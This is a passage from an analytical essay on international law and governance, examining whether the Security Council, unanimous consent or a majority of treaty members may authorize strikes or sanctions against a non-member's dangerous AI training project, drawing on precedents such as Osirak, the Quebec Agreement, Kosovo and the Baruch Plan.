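Article 103 of the Charter also gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over their obligations under any other agreement. Article XII permits strikes but does not require them, so a party can obey both texts by not striking. But if the Security Council ordered sanctions on a state that had struck a non-party, the other parties would have to impose them, despite their promise not to punish it.

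MIRI could reply that Article XII only recognizes a right that states already have. The article opens by invoking self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, and MIRI writes that the agreement "acknowledges" a right to conduct such operations. Elsewhere, however, MIRI describes Article XII as authorizing them, and the draft uses the same word. If the article records the existing right of self-defence, a strike on the sixth state is lawful only if an unfinished training run counts as an actual or imminent attack, which it probably does not. If the article creates a new right, the parties can create it only against one another, so it would not make a strike on the sixth state lawful.

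None of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite shows that the members of a treaty can punish an outsider on their own authority. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council approves force in advance. The Council also imposed the sanctions they cite against North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2025 strikes on Iran show only that governments sometimes take such action.

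The same gap exists when a party leaves. Article XV requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to remove or disable its large AI chip clusters. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves, but the other parties can no longer rely on its membership as consent, and it can argue that it has the same protection as a state that never joined.

The best hope for the draft is that nearly every state joins, as Scher and colleagues expect if Washington and Beijing lead the coalition. Governments might then gradually accept a wider reading of self-defence, and their practice could change the law. That would take years, and the states most likely to be bombed would object throughout.

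### A small party strikes a non-party

Suppose E has joined the treaty, though not the Council, and bombs a data centre in the sixth state, which has stayed out of the treaty. E publishes its statement, and the other parties are barred from retaliating if they accept that the action was measured. The sixth state has made no such promise, so it can complain to the Security Council, cut off trade with E and its friends, or attack E's data centres. The draft does not oblige anyone to defend E or share its losses. It therefore gives little help to a state whose strike would benefit everyone but which would face the retaliation alone.

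The United States and China then review the strike. If both think E acted wrongly, they can make it give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. If either is E's ally or likes the result, there is no consensus and no finding. Knowing this beforehand, E would be sensible to ask its ally first. One great power would then in effect be giving prior approval in private, while the other parties learned of the strike from E's statement. A small state without such an ally would face a real risk of punishment and would probably leave strikes to others.

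### A Council member strikes a non-party

Now suppose the United States carries out the strike, against a state with close ties to China. China asks the Council to find that the strike was unnecessary, the United States disagrees, and the Council makes no finding. The parties promised not to punish actions that meet the conditions in Article XII, but without a ruling each must decide for itself whether the strike met them. China might decide it did not and impose sanctions, which the United States would call a breach of the treaty.

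Washington might also be able to prolong the operation. An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped. The draft does not say which body certifies this, but Washington could block a certificate from either the Council or the technical body.

China would still have some leverage. The Council needs Chinese agreement for every inspection, budget and choice of director, so China could halt the treaty's ordinary work until the United States offered compensation or accepted limits on further strikes. The United States would expect this and might well consult China before acting. But if China carried out the threat, inspections would stop everywhere, giving any government that wanted to hide a training run a chance to do so.

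## The view that only the UN Security Council may authorize

A treaty among the five cannot bind the sixth state, but the sixth state has almost certainly joined the United Nations. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Article 24 they agree that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace. Supporters of this view can therefore argue that the sixth state consented to the Council's authority long ago, and that a vote among the five cannot provide such consent. The requirement for Council authorization applies to strikes, sabotage serious enough to count as force, and sanctions that every country must apply, so supporters need not object if the five stop selling chips to the sixth state.

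### How the Council reaches a decision

The Council has five permanent members, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. If A brought the Council its report, the members would have to decide under Article 39 whether the outside project was a threat to the peace. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, the Council must make this finding before any enforcement. A threat is enough, so A would not have to show that anyone was about to attack, as it would if it claimed self-defence.

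Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse while the Council decides what to do. It might tell the sixth state to stop training and admit inspectors. Sanctions under Article 41 can cut communications as well as trade, so the Council could have members disconnect a data centre from their networks. Article 42 allows force, and the Council can skip sanctions if it considers that they would be inadequate. With three weeks left, A would surely argue that they would be. Since states never gave the Council forces of its own, it would have to authorize willing governments to attack, as it did in November 1990 against the Iraqi army in Kuwait.

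Each decision needs nine votes, and under Article 27(3) these must include the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice the Council has long allowed proposals to pass when a permanent member abstains, so a permanent member can veto a proposal only by voting against it. Seven elected members can also stop a proposal by withholding their votes. When the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, a party to the dispute must abstain, but Article 27 does not require this under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of running a dangerous project could therefore veto sanctions against itself.

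The procedure would also expose A's evidence. Fifteen governments would hear it, and Article 32 requires the Council to invite a state that is party to a dispute to join the discussion without a vote. The sixth state's ambassador could therefore be present while A described what its informant had seen. The Council can meet in private first, but any member friendly to the sixth state would presumably pass on what it heard. A resolution could permit sabotage without describing it by authorizing "all necessary means", but the target would by then be expecting some kind of action.

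### The bombing of Osirak

The Council debated a preventive strike at length in June 1981, after Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, set out his government's fears in a speech on 12 June (UN Security Council 1981). Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and had refused even to sign an armistice in 1949. France had agreed to supply Iraq with about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, of which 12 had arrived. Two more shipments would bring the total to 36, which Blum said was enough for a bomb. Iraq could also use the reactor to make plutonium, enough for perhaps one bomb a year.

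Prime Minister Menachem Begin put the question to his cabinet in October 1980. The ministers reportedly voted ten to six for a strike, against the advice of the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They left the date to Begin and a small group. Begin called off a raid planned for 10 May 1981 after Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, learned of it and urged him to stop. On 7 June eight American-made F-16s, escorted by F-15s, crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace without permission and destroyed the reactor. They attacked late on a Sunday, when Israel expected the foreign staff to have gone home. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to most later accounts.

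Blum called the strike self-defence under Article 51 and dismissed the Caroline test as absurd in a nuclear age. His argument about timing resembles the one A might make. He said the reactor was weeks from starting up, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel therefore had to act before it started up, even though an Iraqi bomb was years away. He said diplomacy had failed, and listed appeals to Iraq's suppliers, friendly governments and the General Assembly, but no request to the Security Council.

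That omission came up at the last meeting, on 19 June. Blum had twice quoted Sir Humphrey Waldock, then President of the International Court of Justice, as saying that a state need not wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. *Security Council Official Records, Thirty-Sixth Year, 2288th Meeting* (UN Security Council, 1981) records that an Iraqi delegate then read out the whole passage. Waldock had written that states have an "imperative duty" to go to the United Nations when a grave threat develops, and may strike first only if the UN fails them and an attack is plainly imminent.

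The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Sigvard Eklund, testified that in January his inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material. Secret plutonium production would have required a blanket of uranium around the reactor core, which an inspector could see. Blum replied that Iraq could reject individual inspectors, had several days' notice even of surprise visits and had to show only what it had declared. Both could be right, because counting Iraq's uranium could not show what Saddam Hussein meant to do in five years' time. Uganda's delegate thought the dispute about Iraq's capability was irrelevant, because no armed attack on Israel had taken place.

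All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the Agency's inspection system. It called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. It also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", but it imposed no sanctions and set no deadline.

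### Why the United States voted in favour

The United States had reasons to condemn its ally Israel. The attack had damaged American efforts to broker peace in the Middle East, and the US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy. *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid* (Stoessel, 1981) records that President Ronald Reagan approved a strategy for the debate on the day it opened. Kirkpatrick said publicly that her government would accept no decision that harmed Israel's basic interests or punished it unfairly, and she thanked Iraq's foreign minister for his restraint in the negotiations.

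Iraq's foreign minister complained to the Council that the resolution lacked sanctions because the United States could veto them. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Uganda and Tunisia had also wanted stronger measures. The possibility of an American veto therefore decided the outcome, although nobody cast one. Leaving out sanctions secured the American vote and made the condemnation of Israel unanimous, but it also let Israel ignore the resolution. Israel never paid compensation, and its reactor at Dimona is still closed to IAEA inspectors. When Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, the Council took no action.

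The penalties Israel did face came mostly from outside the Council. American law allowed it to use the F-16s only for legitimate self-defence, and the administration suspended further deliveries while its lawyers reviewed the strike, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. The suspension began nine days before the Council voted. By July the two governments said they had cleared up their misunderstandings. Then Israel bombed Beirut, and the suspension lasted until August, when Reagan released sixteen aircraft, as NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel* reported. The atomic agency's members also cut off technical aid to Israel that autumn. Iraq wanted them to suspend Israel altogether, and an internal paper from the U.S. Department of State (1981) describes American efforts to gather the third of the votes needed to block this.

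According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, Israeli officials told American diplomats several times in the year before the raid that they meant to strike. They did not give a date, and the raid still surprised the White House. Kirkpatrick denied any advance knowledge, but other governments could easily suspect that the United States had acquiesced, as they might suspect D in the five-member case.

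### The case for asking the Council first

The best-known defence of this view comes from the High-level Panel, a group of former ministers and officials whom Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In its 2004 report, the Panel accepted that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. For a more distant threat, it said, a government with good arguments and evidence for using force should take them to the Council, which may choose to authorize it. The Panel saw no need to rewrite Article 51 of the UN Charter. It reasoned that the world is full of perceived threats, and that if one state may attack on its own forecast, all states may.

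The Panel also gave the Council five tests: how serious the threat is, whether the main purpose is to stop it, whether anything short of force would work, whether the force is the minimum needed, and whether acting is likely to leave things worse than not acting. A's report might meet the first test but would have difficulty meeting the third, since nobody has yet asked the sixth state for an inspection.

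An audience that includes unfriendly governments can catch mistakes that allies miss. In early 2003 the United States told the Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. France, Germany and Russia wanted more inspections. The United States and its partners gave up on a resolution authorizing force and invaded anyway. Investigators later found no stockpiles. The governments that had asked for more inspections had their own motives, and some also suspected Iraq of having weapons, but they were right that the evidence did not yet justify a war.

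The Council can also act quickly. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened in August 1990 and imposed sanctions four days later. It took five days to respond to North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. A's three weeks would be enough if the permanent members wanted to act.

 

The Panel also argued that if the Council refuses to act against a distant threat, there must still be time to negotiate, deter and contain, and to reconsider force later. This argument is less convincing for AI. Blum argued about Osirak that the chance to remove a threat can be about to pass while the threat is still distant, and the same may be true of a training run. But Israel's cabinet had voted more than seven months before the strike, so Israel had time to go to the Council. Its better excuse is that doing so would have warned Iraq, which could have strengthened its air defences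 or hurried to load the fuel. A Council debate would warn an AI developer in the same way. Asking first would therefore hinder A only a little if it wants sanctions or inspections, but a lot if it wants a surprise attack.

### The veto

The main objection is that a permanent member can block action against a project on its own soil or an ally's. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have a veto. If the sixth state is China, the Council will authorize nothing against it. If the sixth state is a close American ally, the Osirak debate suggests how far Washington would let the Council go. The rule would also treat the two projects unequally if A were a permanent member, because A could veto action against the joint project while asking the Council to act against the outsider.

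Critics of the 2004 Panel thought this consequence unacceptable even in cases that didn't involve AI. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that, on the Panel's reasoning, a genocide would have to be allowed to continue whenever the Council was deadlocked. It cites Tanzania's invasion of Idi Amin's Uganda and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, which went ahead without the Council's permission. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could make the same argument for acting against an AI project, with more lives at stake.

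A defender can answer that the veto exists to keep the United Nations from going to war with a great power. Removing it would not make a strike on an American or Chinese data centre safer, since the target would still have nuclear weapons. This is a good argument about the permanent members' own projects, but it is weaker for their allies' projects, since many of those allies have no nuclear weapons. It also does not explain why a veto should stop sanctions.

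Permanent members sometimes vote against their allies. China has a defence treaty with North Korea, yet it repeatedly supported sanctions on the country between 2006 and 2017. That cooperation did not last, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The Council can also limit the veto in advance, as it did in the arrangement that restored sanctions on Iran in 2025. The 2004 Panel saw no practical way to take the veto from the states that have it, and asked them only not to use it in cases such as genocide.

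### Going to the General Assembly

The Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace procedure in November 1950, when the Soviet Union was vetoing Council decisions on the Korean War. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members can call the session, and the veto does not apply to that vote. The recommendation needs the support of two thirds of the states voting.

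Under the Uniting for Peace resolution, the UN General Assembly can only recommend measures, and no state has to follow its recommendations. The Charter also requires the Assembly to refer any question on which "action is necessary" to the Security Council, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice read this to mean that only the Council can order coercive action. More important here, Uniting for Peace mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An unfinished training run could at most be a threat to the peace. The Assembly could therefore recommend sanctions against the outside project, but the resolution gives it no basis for recommending a strike.

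The Assembly's votes have often had little effect on the states they were aimed at. In November 1981 it called the Osirak raid an act of aggression and urged states to stop arming Israel. Only Israel and the United States voted against. The United States had released the F-16s three months earlier and kept supplying weapons. In March 2022, after a Russian veto, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but it did not. But a two-thirds vote would show A how many governments were willing to join its sanctions, and sanctions on chips work better when more suppliers take part.

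### Could an AI project be a threat to the peace?

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the term broadly. In January 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. The Council repeated this in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep such weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. In 2014 it also called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had attacked anyone. That precedent fits the fear that a developer will lose control of its system, which also involves no hostile intent. However, the Ebola resolution did not authorize force, and the affected states, which had asked for help, welcomed it.

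So the Council could probably make the finding if its members agreed, but its meetings on AI suggest that they do not yet. At the first, in July 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. The Council held further meetings on AI in December 2024 and in September 2025, when the American representative rejected centralized international control of the technology. None of the three meetings produced a resolution. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Council on the dangers, according to the Associated Press. A briefing can prepare members for a vote, but they would still have to agree on a finding against a particular project.

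The other difficulty would be evidence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That might support a general statement about AI, but it would not show whether the sixth state's project was dangerous. In nuclear cases the Council can rely on a treaty that defines what is forbidden and an agency that sends inspectors, but it has neither for AI. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 covers only non-military uses and cannot inspect anyone.

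A might do better to ask the Council to order a pause. In July 2006 the Council used Article 40 to order Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, without expressly declaring Iran's programme a threat to the peace. With nine votes and no veto, it could likewise order the sixth state to stop training and admit inspectors. But the Council gave the Iran order ten months after the atomic agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, and took nearly five more months to impose sanctions when Iran kept enriching.

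## The view that every member must consent

If the Security Council will not act, A has to go back to its four partners, and on this view it needs all of them to consent. D or E alone could stop the operation. NATO has a rule of this kind, and the alliance that built the first atomic bomb had one for a few years.

### Why a member might insist on a veto

The best argument for a veto is that retaliation may fall on every member. In the earlier example with invented numbers, B's strike left each of its partners 4 worse off, so any of them would have vetoed it, and the group would have been better off.

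A veto need not block an operation that is worth carrying out. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that if a proposal benefits a group overall, the members who gain can compensate those who lose until everyone agrees. Suppose a strike is worth 10 to each of the five, and the sixth state retaliates only against D, at a cost of 20. D would be 10 worse off and would refuse. If the other four each gave D 3, perhaps through access to their markets, all five would come out ahead. But D knows the others stand to gain 40 in total, so it could demand most of that, and three weeks may not be long enough to settle on a price.

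A member that loses a vote on a strike may also leave. D would take its engineers and any data centres on its territory, and could become an outside project itself. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command, partly because he feared that American wars elsewhere would drag France in. He hadn't lost a vote, since NATO holds none.

For the same reason, states join more readily if they can keep a veto, as the great powers did on the Security Council. E might never sign up to a project that could make it a target against its will. But some governments would rather not have that power. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO meant to decide on using nuclear weapons, describes Danish officials in the mid-1950s who worried that voters would press the government to refuse if they knew Denmark could influence the decision.

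### The Quebec Agreement

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". Each also needed the other's consent before telling anyone else about the work. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project from Washington and settle disputes about what the agreement meant, but using the bomb did not require Canada's consent.

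This is the closest precedent for the five members, because two states were building a dangerous technology together and each could forbid the other to use it on outsiders. But the eventual target was an enemy in a declared war, and the clause covered only the weapon they had built together. A similar clause in the joint project's rules would cover attacks using the project's AI systems, but it would not stop B from sending its own bombers.

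Britain gave its consent almost routinely. On 30 April 1945 its military representative in Washington, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, mainly discussed what form the consent should take. Churchill initialled the consent on 1 July. Three days later, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Wilson told the committee that Britain concurred in using the weapon against Japan, and the committee took note.

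Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that this was blanket consent, covering Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose. Churchill gave it twelve days before the first test of an atomic bomb, and he had lost office by the time the bombs fell on Japan. His successor, Clement Attlee, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon when he took over.

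### How real the British veto was

The official British historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain had been too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that British leaders hoped readily consenting would keep atomic cooperation going after the war. President Harry Truman apparently took a similar view. In a memoir passage quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, he wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his.

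Hymans agrees that Britain could hardly have vetoed a bombing that Washington was determined to carry out. But he disputes the idea that nobody in London had doubts. Anderson and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, both had them. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, suggested to the US Secretary of War on his own initiative that Japan be given 48 hours' warning. When Anderson asked Churchill to let more people in on the secret, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" He kept the military chiefs and most of his cabinet too poorly informed to object.

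Hymans thinks British officials might have influenced American thinking if they had been free to press their case from 1944. We can't know, because Churchill stopped them from trying. A veto could be a weak safeguard in the five-member case for a similar reason. If D's prime minister is the only person in D who has seen A's report, D's consent is one person's judgement, and that person may put good relations with A first.

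### What became of the clause

The US Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the clause did not last long because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented the United States from sharing responsibility for nuclear decisions. American officials still spent the following year trying to get rid of the clause.

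In November 1947 two senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, discussed the agreement with Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Lovett's explanation that Britain had partly feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. D has the same worry. Lovett wanted to scrap the clause and move most of Britain's uranium across the Atlantic. Vandenberg said that if the talks failed, he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain.

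The talks succeeded, and on 7 January 1948 the two countries and Canada ended the commitment through a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement that they recorded as the minutes of a committee meeting. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told Congress's atomic energy committee that such an arrangement was not considered to need Senate approval. Britain lost its veto this way when it badly needed American money. E should expect similar pressure if its partners come to regret giving it a veto.

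In December 1950, after Truman told reporters that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under active consideration, Attlee tried to recover some British say over their use. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records Truman's assurance that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Truman refused to put this in writing, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. His advisers then had the promise removed from the copy of the British minutes that the two governments exchanged, though the British kept it in their own files. The public statement mentioned only keeping Britain informed.

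Britain had more say over American bombers based on its own soil. From 1952 the two governments said publicly that using the British bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", in the light of circumstances at the time. The last phrase gave Washington a possible reason to act without British agreement, and the National Security Archive notes that the United States never accepted a veto even on these forces. But the runways were in Britain, which gave it some of the practical power that C has in the five-member case.

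### NATO's consensus rule

NATO describes its procedure as consensus without voting, in which members consult until they reach a decision all can accept. The founding treaty does not make this a general rule. According to a memo from FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, the allies developed it as a practice. It applies in NATO's committees as well as in the North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit.

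Officials usually finish a negotiation with the silence procedure. They circulate a draft with a deadline, and it passes unless a member objects in time. An article on reforming the rule, *To Protect the Pledge*, points out that this lets an ally acquiesce without voting yes. If the five used the procedure, D would count as consenting if it stayed silent until A's deadline passed. That would be quick, but with a one-hour deadline, a government still trying to reach its prime minister would also count as consenting.

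A member can break the silence, as France, Germany and Belgium did in February 2003. The United States had asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* explains that the three governments thought agreeing would give a pretext for that war. NATO then moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and Germany and Belgium dropped their objections. Some US senators proposed abolishing the consensus rule, without success.

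### Kosovo

NATO's nineteen members kept a consensus through eleven weeks of bombing in 1999, which was meant to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking Albanians in Kosovo. On 30 January the Council authorized Secretary General Javier Solana to order air strikes, and he did so on 23 March after negotiations failed. The governments had therefore consented in advance and left the timing to him.

NATO's members did not all consent to the bombing of Yugoslavia in the same sense. Most Greeks opposed the war, and Greece sent no aircraft for the bombing. But it did not block the decision, and it let NATO move troops and supplies through the port of Thessaloniki. Hungary had joined NATO less than two weeks before the bombing began. It shared a border with Yugoslavia, where several hundred thousand ethnic Hungarians lived, yet it opened its airspace to NATO aircraft.

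The Council approved broad phases of the campaign, which began with air defences and widened to other military targets, but it did not vote on individual targets. Britain, France and the United States reviewed the more sensitive targets among themselves, and other governments could object to the use of their aircraft or bases. France held up several targets in and around Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing there. American commanders complained that the reviews slowed them down and gave the Yugoslavs time to adapt.

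The United States also planned some missions, including those of its stealth bombers, outside the NATO process. On 7 May one of these bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. An allied review might not have caught the error, but most of the allies had no chance to question the strike and still shared the blame for it.

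Kosovo is good evidence that a large group can agree to use force and maintain that agreement. It is weaker evidence that the five could do the same, because Yugoslavia had little means of striking back at NATO's members. Greece therefore risked little by going along with a war it disliked. D might be less willing to go along if the sixth state has missiles that can reach it.

### People outside the vote

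Even if all five agree, the operation may harm people whose governments have no vote. In 1943 the Allies worried that Germany would use heavy water from a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, to build a nuclear reactor. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the equipment that February without killing anyone. After the Germans repaired it, American bombers attacked on 16 November and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians.

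The Norwegian government, in exile in London, had not been consulted, and it protested to Britain and the United States that the attack seemed out of all proportion to its aim. Norway was an ally, but the Quebec Agreement, signed three months earlier, gave it no say. The government did not object to every operation that might kill Norwegians. The following February, Norwegian agents, with approval from London, sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany, and fourteen Norwegian civilians drowned.

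The country hosting an outside project may be in a similar position if a foreign company rents data centres there. Asking the host first would risk a leak, but it could also make the strike unnecessary, since a willing government can cut off the electricity.

A neighbour may have even more to lose than the host. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. It could extract plutonium from that fuel, and the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the site. Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders estimated that a war could cause about 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, compared with 52,000 American ones.

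South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said that he had told President Bill Clinton he would not send a single soldier to fight. It is uncertain how much this mattered, because Clinton had not decided to strike, and former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June opened the way to a settlement. Still, it would be hard to defend a rule that gave E a veto over such a strike but not South Korea. One answer is to include in the consultation any state likely to suffer the first retaliation, even if it is not a member of the project.

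The United States and the Soviet Union each sounded out the other about China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. When President Lyndon Johnson's advisers raised the matter again in 1964, the Soviet ambassador seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted, and China tested one that October.

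Five years later, in August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration gave no encouragement, and the following month a senior official said publicly that a wider war would deeply concern it. The Soviets may have been seriously considering an attack or trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating.

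Each power wanted to know whether its strongest rival would acquiesce, because that rival could turn a raid into a world war. Neither was asking for authorization. A refusal was probably not the only reason that neither attacked, since both also had to consider what China might do. But if the sixth state has a nuclear-armed friend, A would have a strong reason to learn that friend's view before asking E for its vote.

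### Consent from parliaments

A cabinet's consent may not be enough under its own country's law. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, normally beforehand. The Bundestag approved German participation in the Kosovo campaign in October 1998, more than five months before the bombing began. In an emergency, a German government can deploy forces before seeking approval, but it must end the deployment if parliament refuses.

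In March 2003, Turkey's parliament vetoed its government's request to let American troops use Turkish territory to invade Iraq from the north. Members voted 264 to 250 in favor, but nineteen abstained, which left the motion three votes short of the majority of those present that the constitution required. The United States had to invade without its northern front. If C's constitution has a similar rule, A could get the consent of all five governments and still be denied the runway.

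American law is looser. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report the use of force to Congress within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. During the Kosovo campaign, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a motion supporting the air strikes, and Clinton continued the strikes past the sixtieth day. For covert action, the president must approve the operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases to eight congressional leaders, but does not need their consent. Other members of the joint project could copy this arrangement for sabotage but give the small group of legislators a vote.

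### Getting past a single objector

The usual complaint about unanimity is gridlock. The outside state can block action by winning over just one member, and a single mistaken government can keep the group from acting on a real threat. The rule can also weaken deterrence. During the Cold War, West German officials wanted a say in the use of NATO's nuclear weapons, but they recognized that giving several allies a veto, or a finger on the "safety catch", would make the alliance's threat less believable.

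Abstention can help when a member dislikes an operation but does not want to stop it. Under the European Union's foreign policy rules, a government can abstain with a formal declaration. It then does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct it. If the abstainers make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained in 2022 to avoid paying for lethal weapons for Ukraine. NATO had a less formal version in the 1980s, which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls "consensus-minus-one". A few holdouts recorded their reservations in footnotes and the decision went ahead.

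The alliance could also let members consent without taking part, as Greece did over Kosovo. This works if B has enough aircraft of its own, but not if the objector is C and the mission needs C's air base. Neither device would necessarily protect D, because the sixth state might ignore a footnote when choosing where to retaliate.

Members could also consent in advance to defined cases. In talks with the United States in the early 1950s, Canada was willing to promise that if the Soviets attacked North America or any NATO ally, the Americans could use its bases and airspace for nuclear attacks without asking. It had strong reservations about promising the same for an attack on American forces elsewhere. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American presidents similarly authorized their own commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as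 an attack by incoming bombers, while trying to prevent their use in others.

The five could likewise agree now that A and B may disrupt a project if it exceeds a stated amount of computing power and its host has refused an inspection, while still requiring a unanimous vote for bombing. But an air raid is much easier to recognize than the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous. If the members define the cases narrowly, the next emergency may not fit any of them, while a broad definition would mean that D had given up its veto without knowing which projects A and B would disrupt.

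Advance consent can also outlast the government that gave it, as Churchill's did. Britain and the United States later dealt with this by reaffirming their understandings on nuclear consultation whenever a new president or prime minister took office. The five could go further and let each member's consent lapse after an election unless the new government renewed it, but a crisis might then occur in the weeks before D's new government renewed its consent.

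## The view that a majority or a small committee may decide

If D has just held an election and its new government wants a month to study A's report, the sixth state can use that month to offer D a trade agreement. On this view, one member's delay should not hold up the decision. Three of the five members could go ahead without D, or all five could have agreed beforehand to let a few of them decide.

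### Why one member should not be able to stop the rest

Under a unanimity rule, the sixth state needs to win over only one government to protect its project. If the five require a two-thirds vote, which means four votes, it needs to win over two. If they decide by simple majority, it needs three.

D might refuse consent even if it isn't corrupt, because its cabinet is frightened or close to an election, or because one of its ministers is working for the sixth state. None of these reasons bears on whether the outside project is safe, but if D has a veto, any of them could keep the project running. Majority voting also reduces what D can demand for its consent, because the others can look for a third vote elsewhere.

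Supporters can add that a veto also forces a risk on members who did not agree to it, which is what defenders of unanimity object to when a majority overrides D. If A is right that the outsider will lose control of its system, D's refusal exposes the other four to a disaster they voted to prevent.

A small committee is quicker and leaks less, but it is easier to capture. If it has three members and decides by majority, the sixth state needs to win over only two of them, provided it can find out who they are.

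### The Baruch Plan

American officials made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in 1946. They proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous enough to lead to a weapon, and license the rest. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the report behind the plan left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the presidential adviser Truman chose as negotiator, insisted on adding penalties that no veto could block.

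Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted fixed penalties for five offences, ranging from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. He said that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

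A has three weeks instead of a year, so the argument from speed is stronger for A. But Baruch expected better evidence. Since only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would plainly be breaking the rules. A has an informant's report about a project that may be legal where it operates.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. He refused to give up the veto. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose majority votes. The American plan would also have let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records Gromyko's charge that the proposals were one-sided and meant to secure a monopoly for one country.

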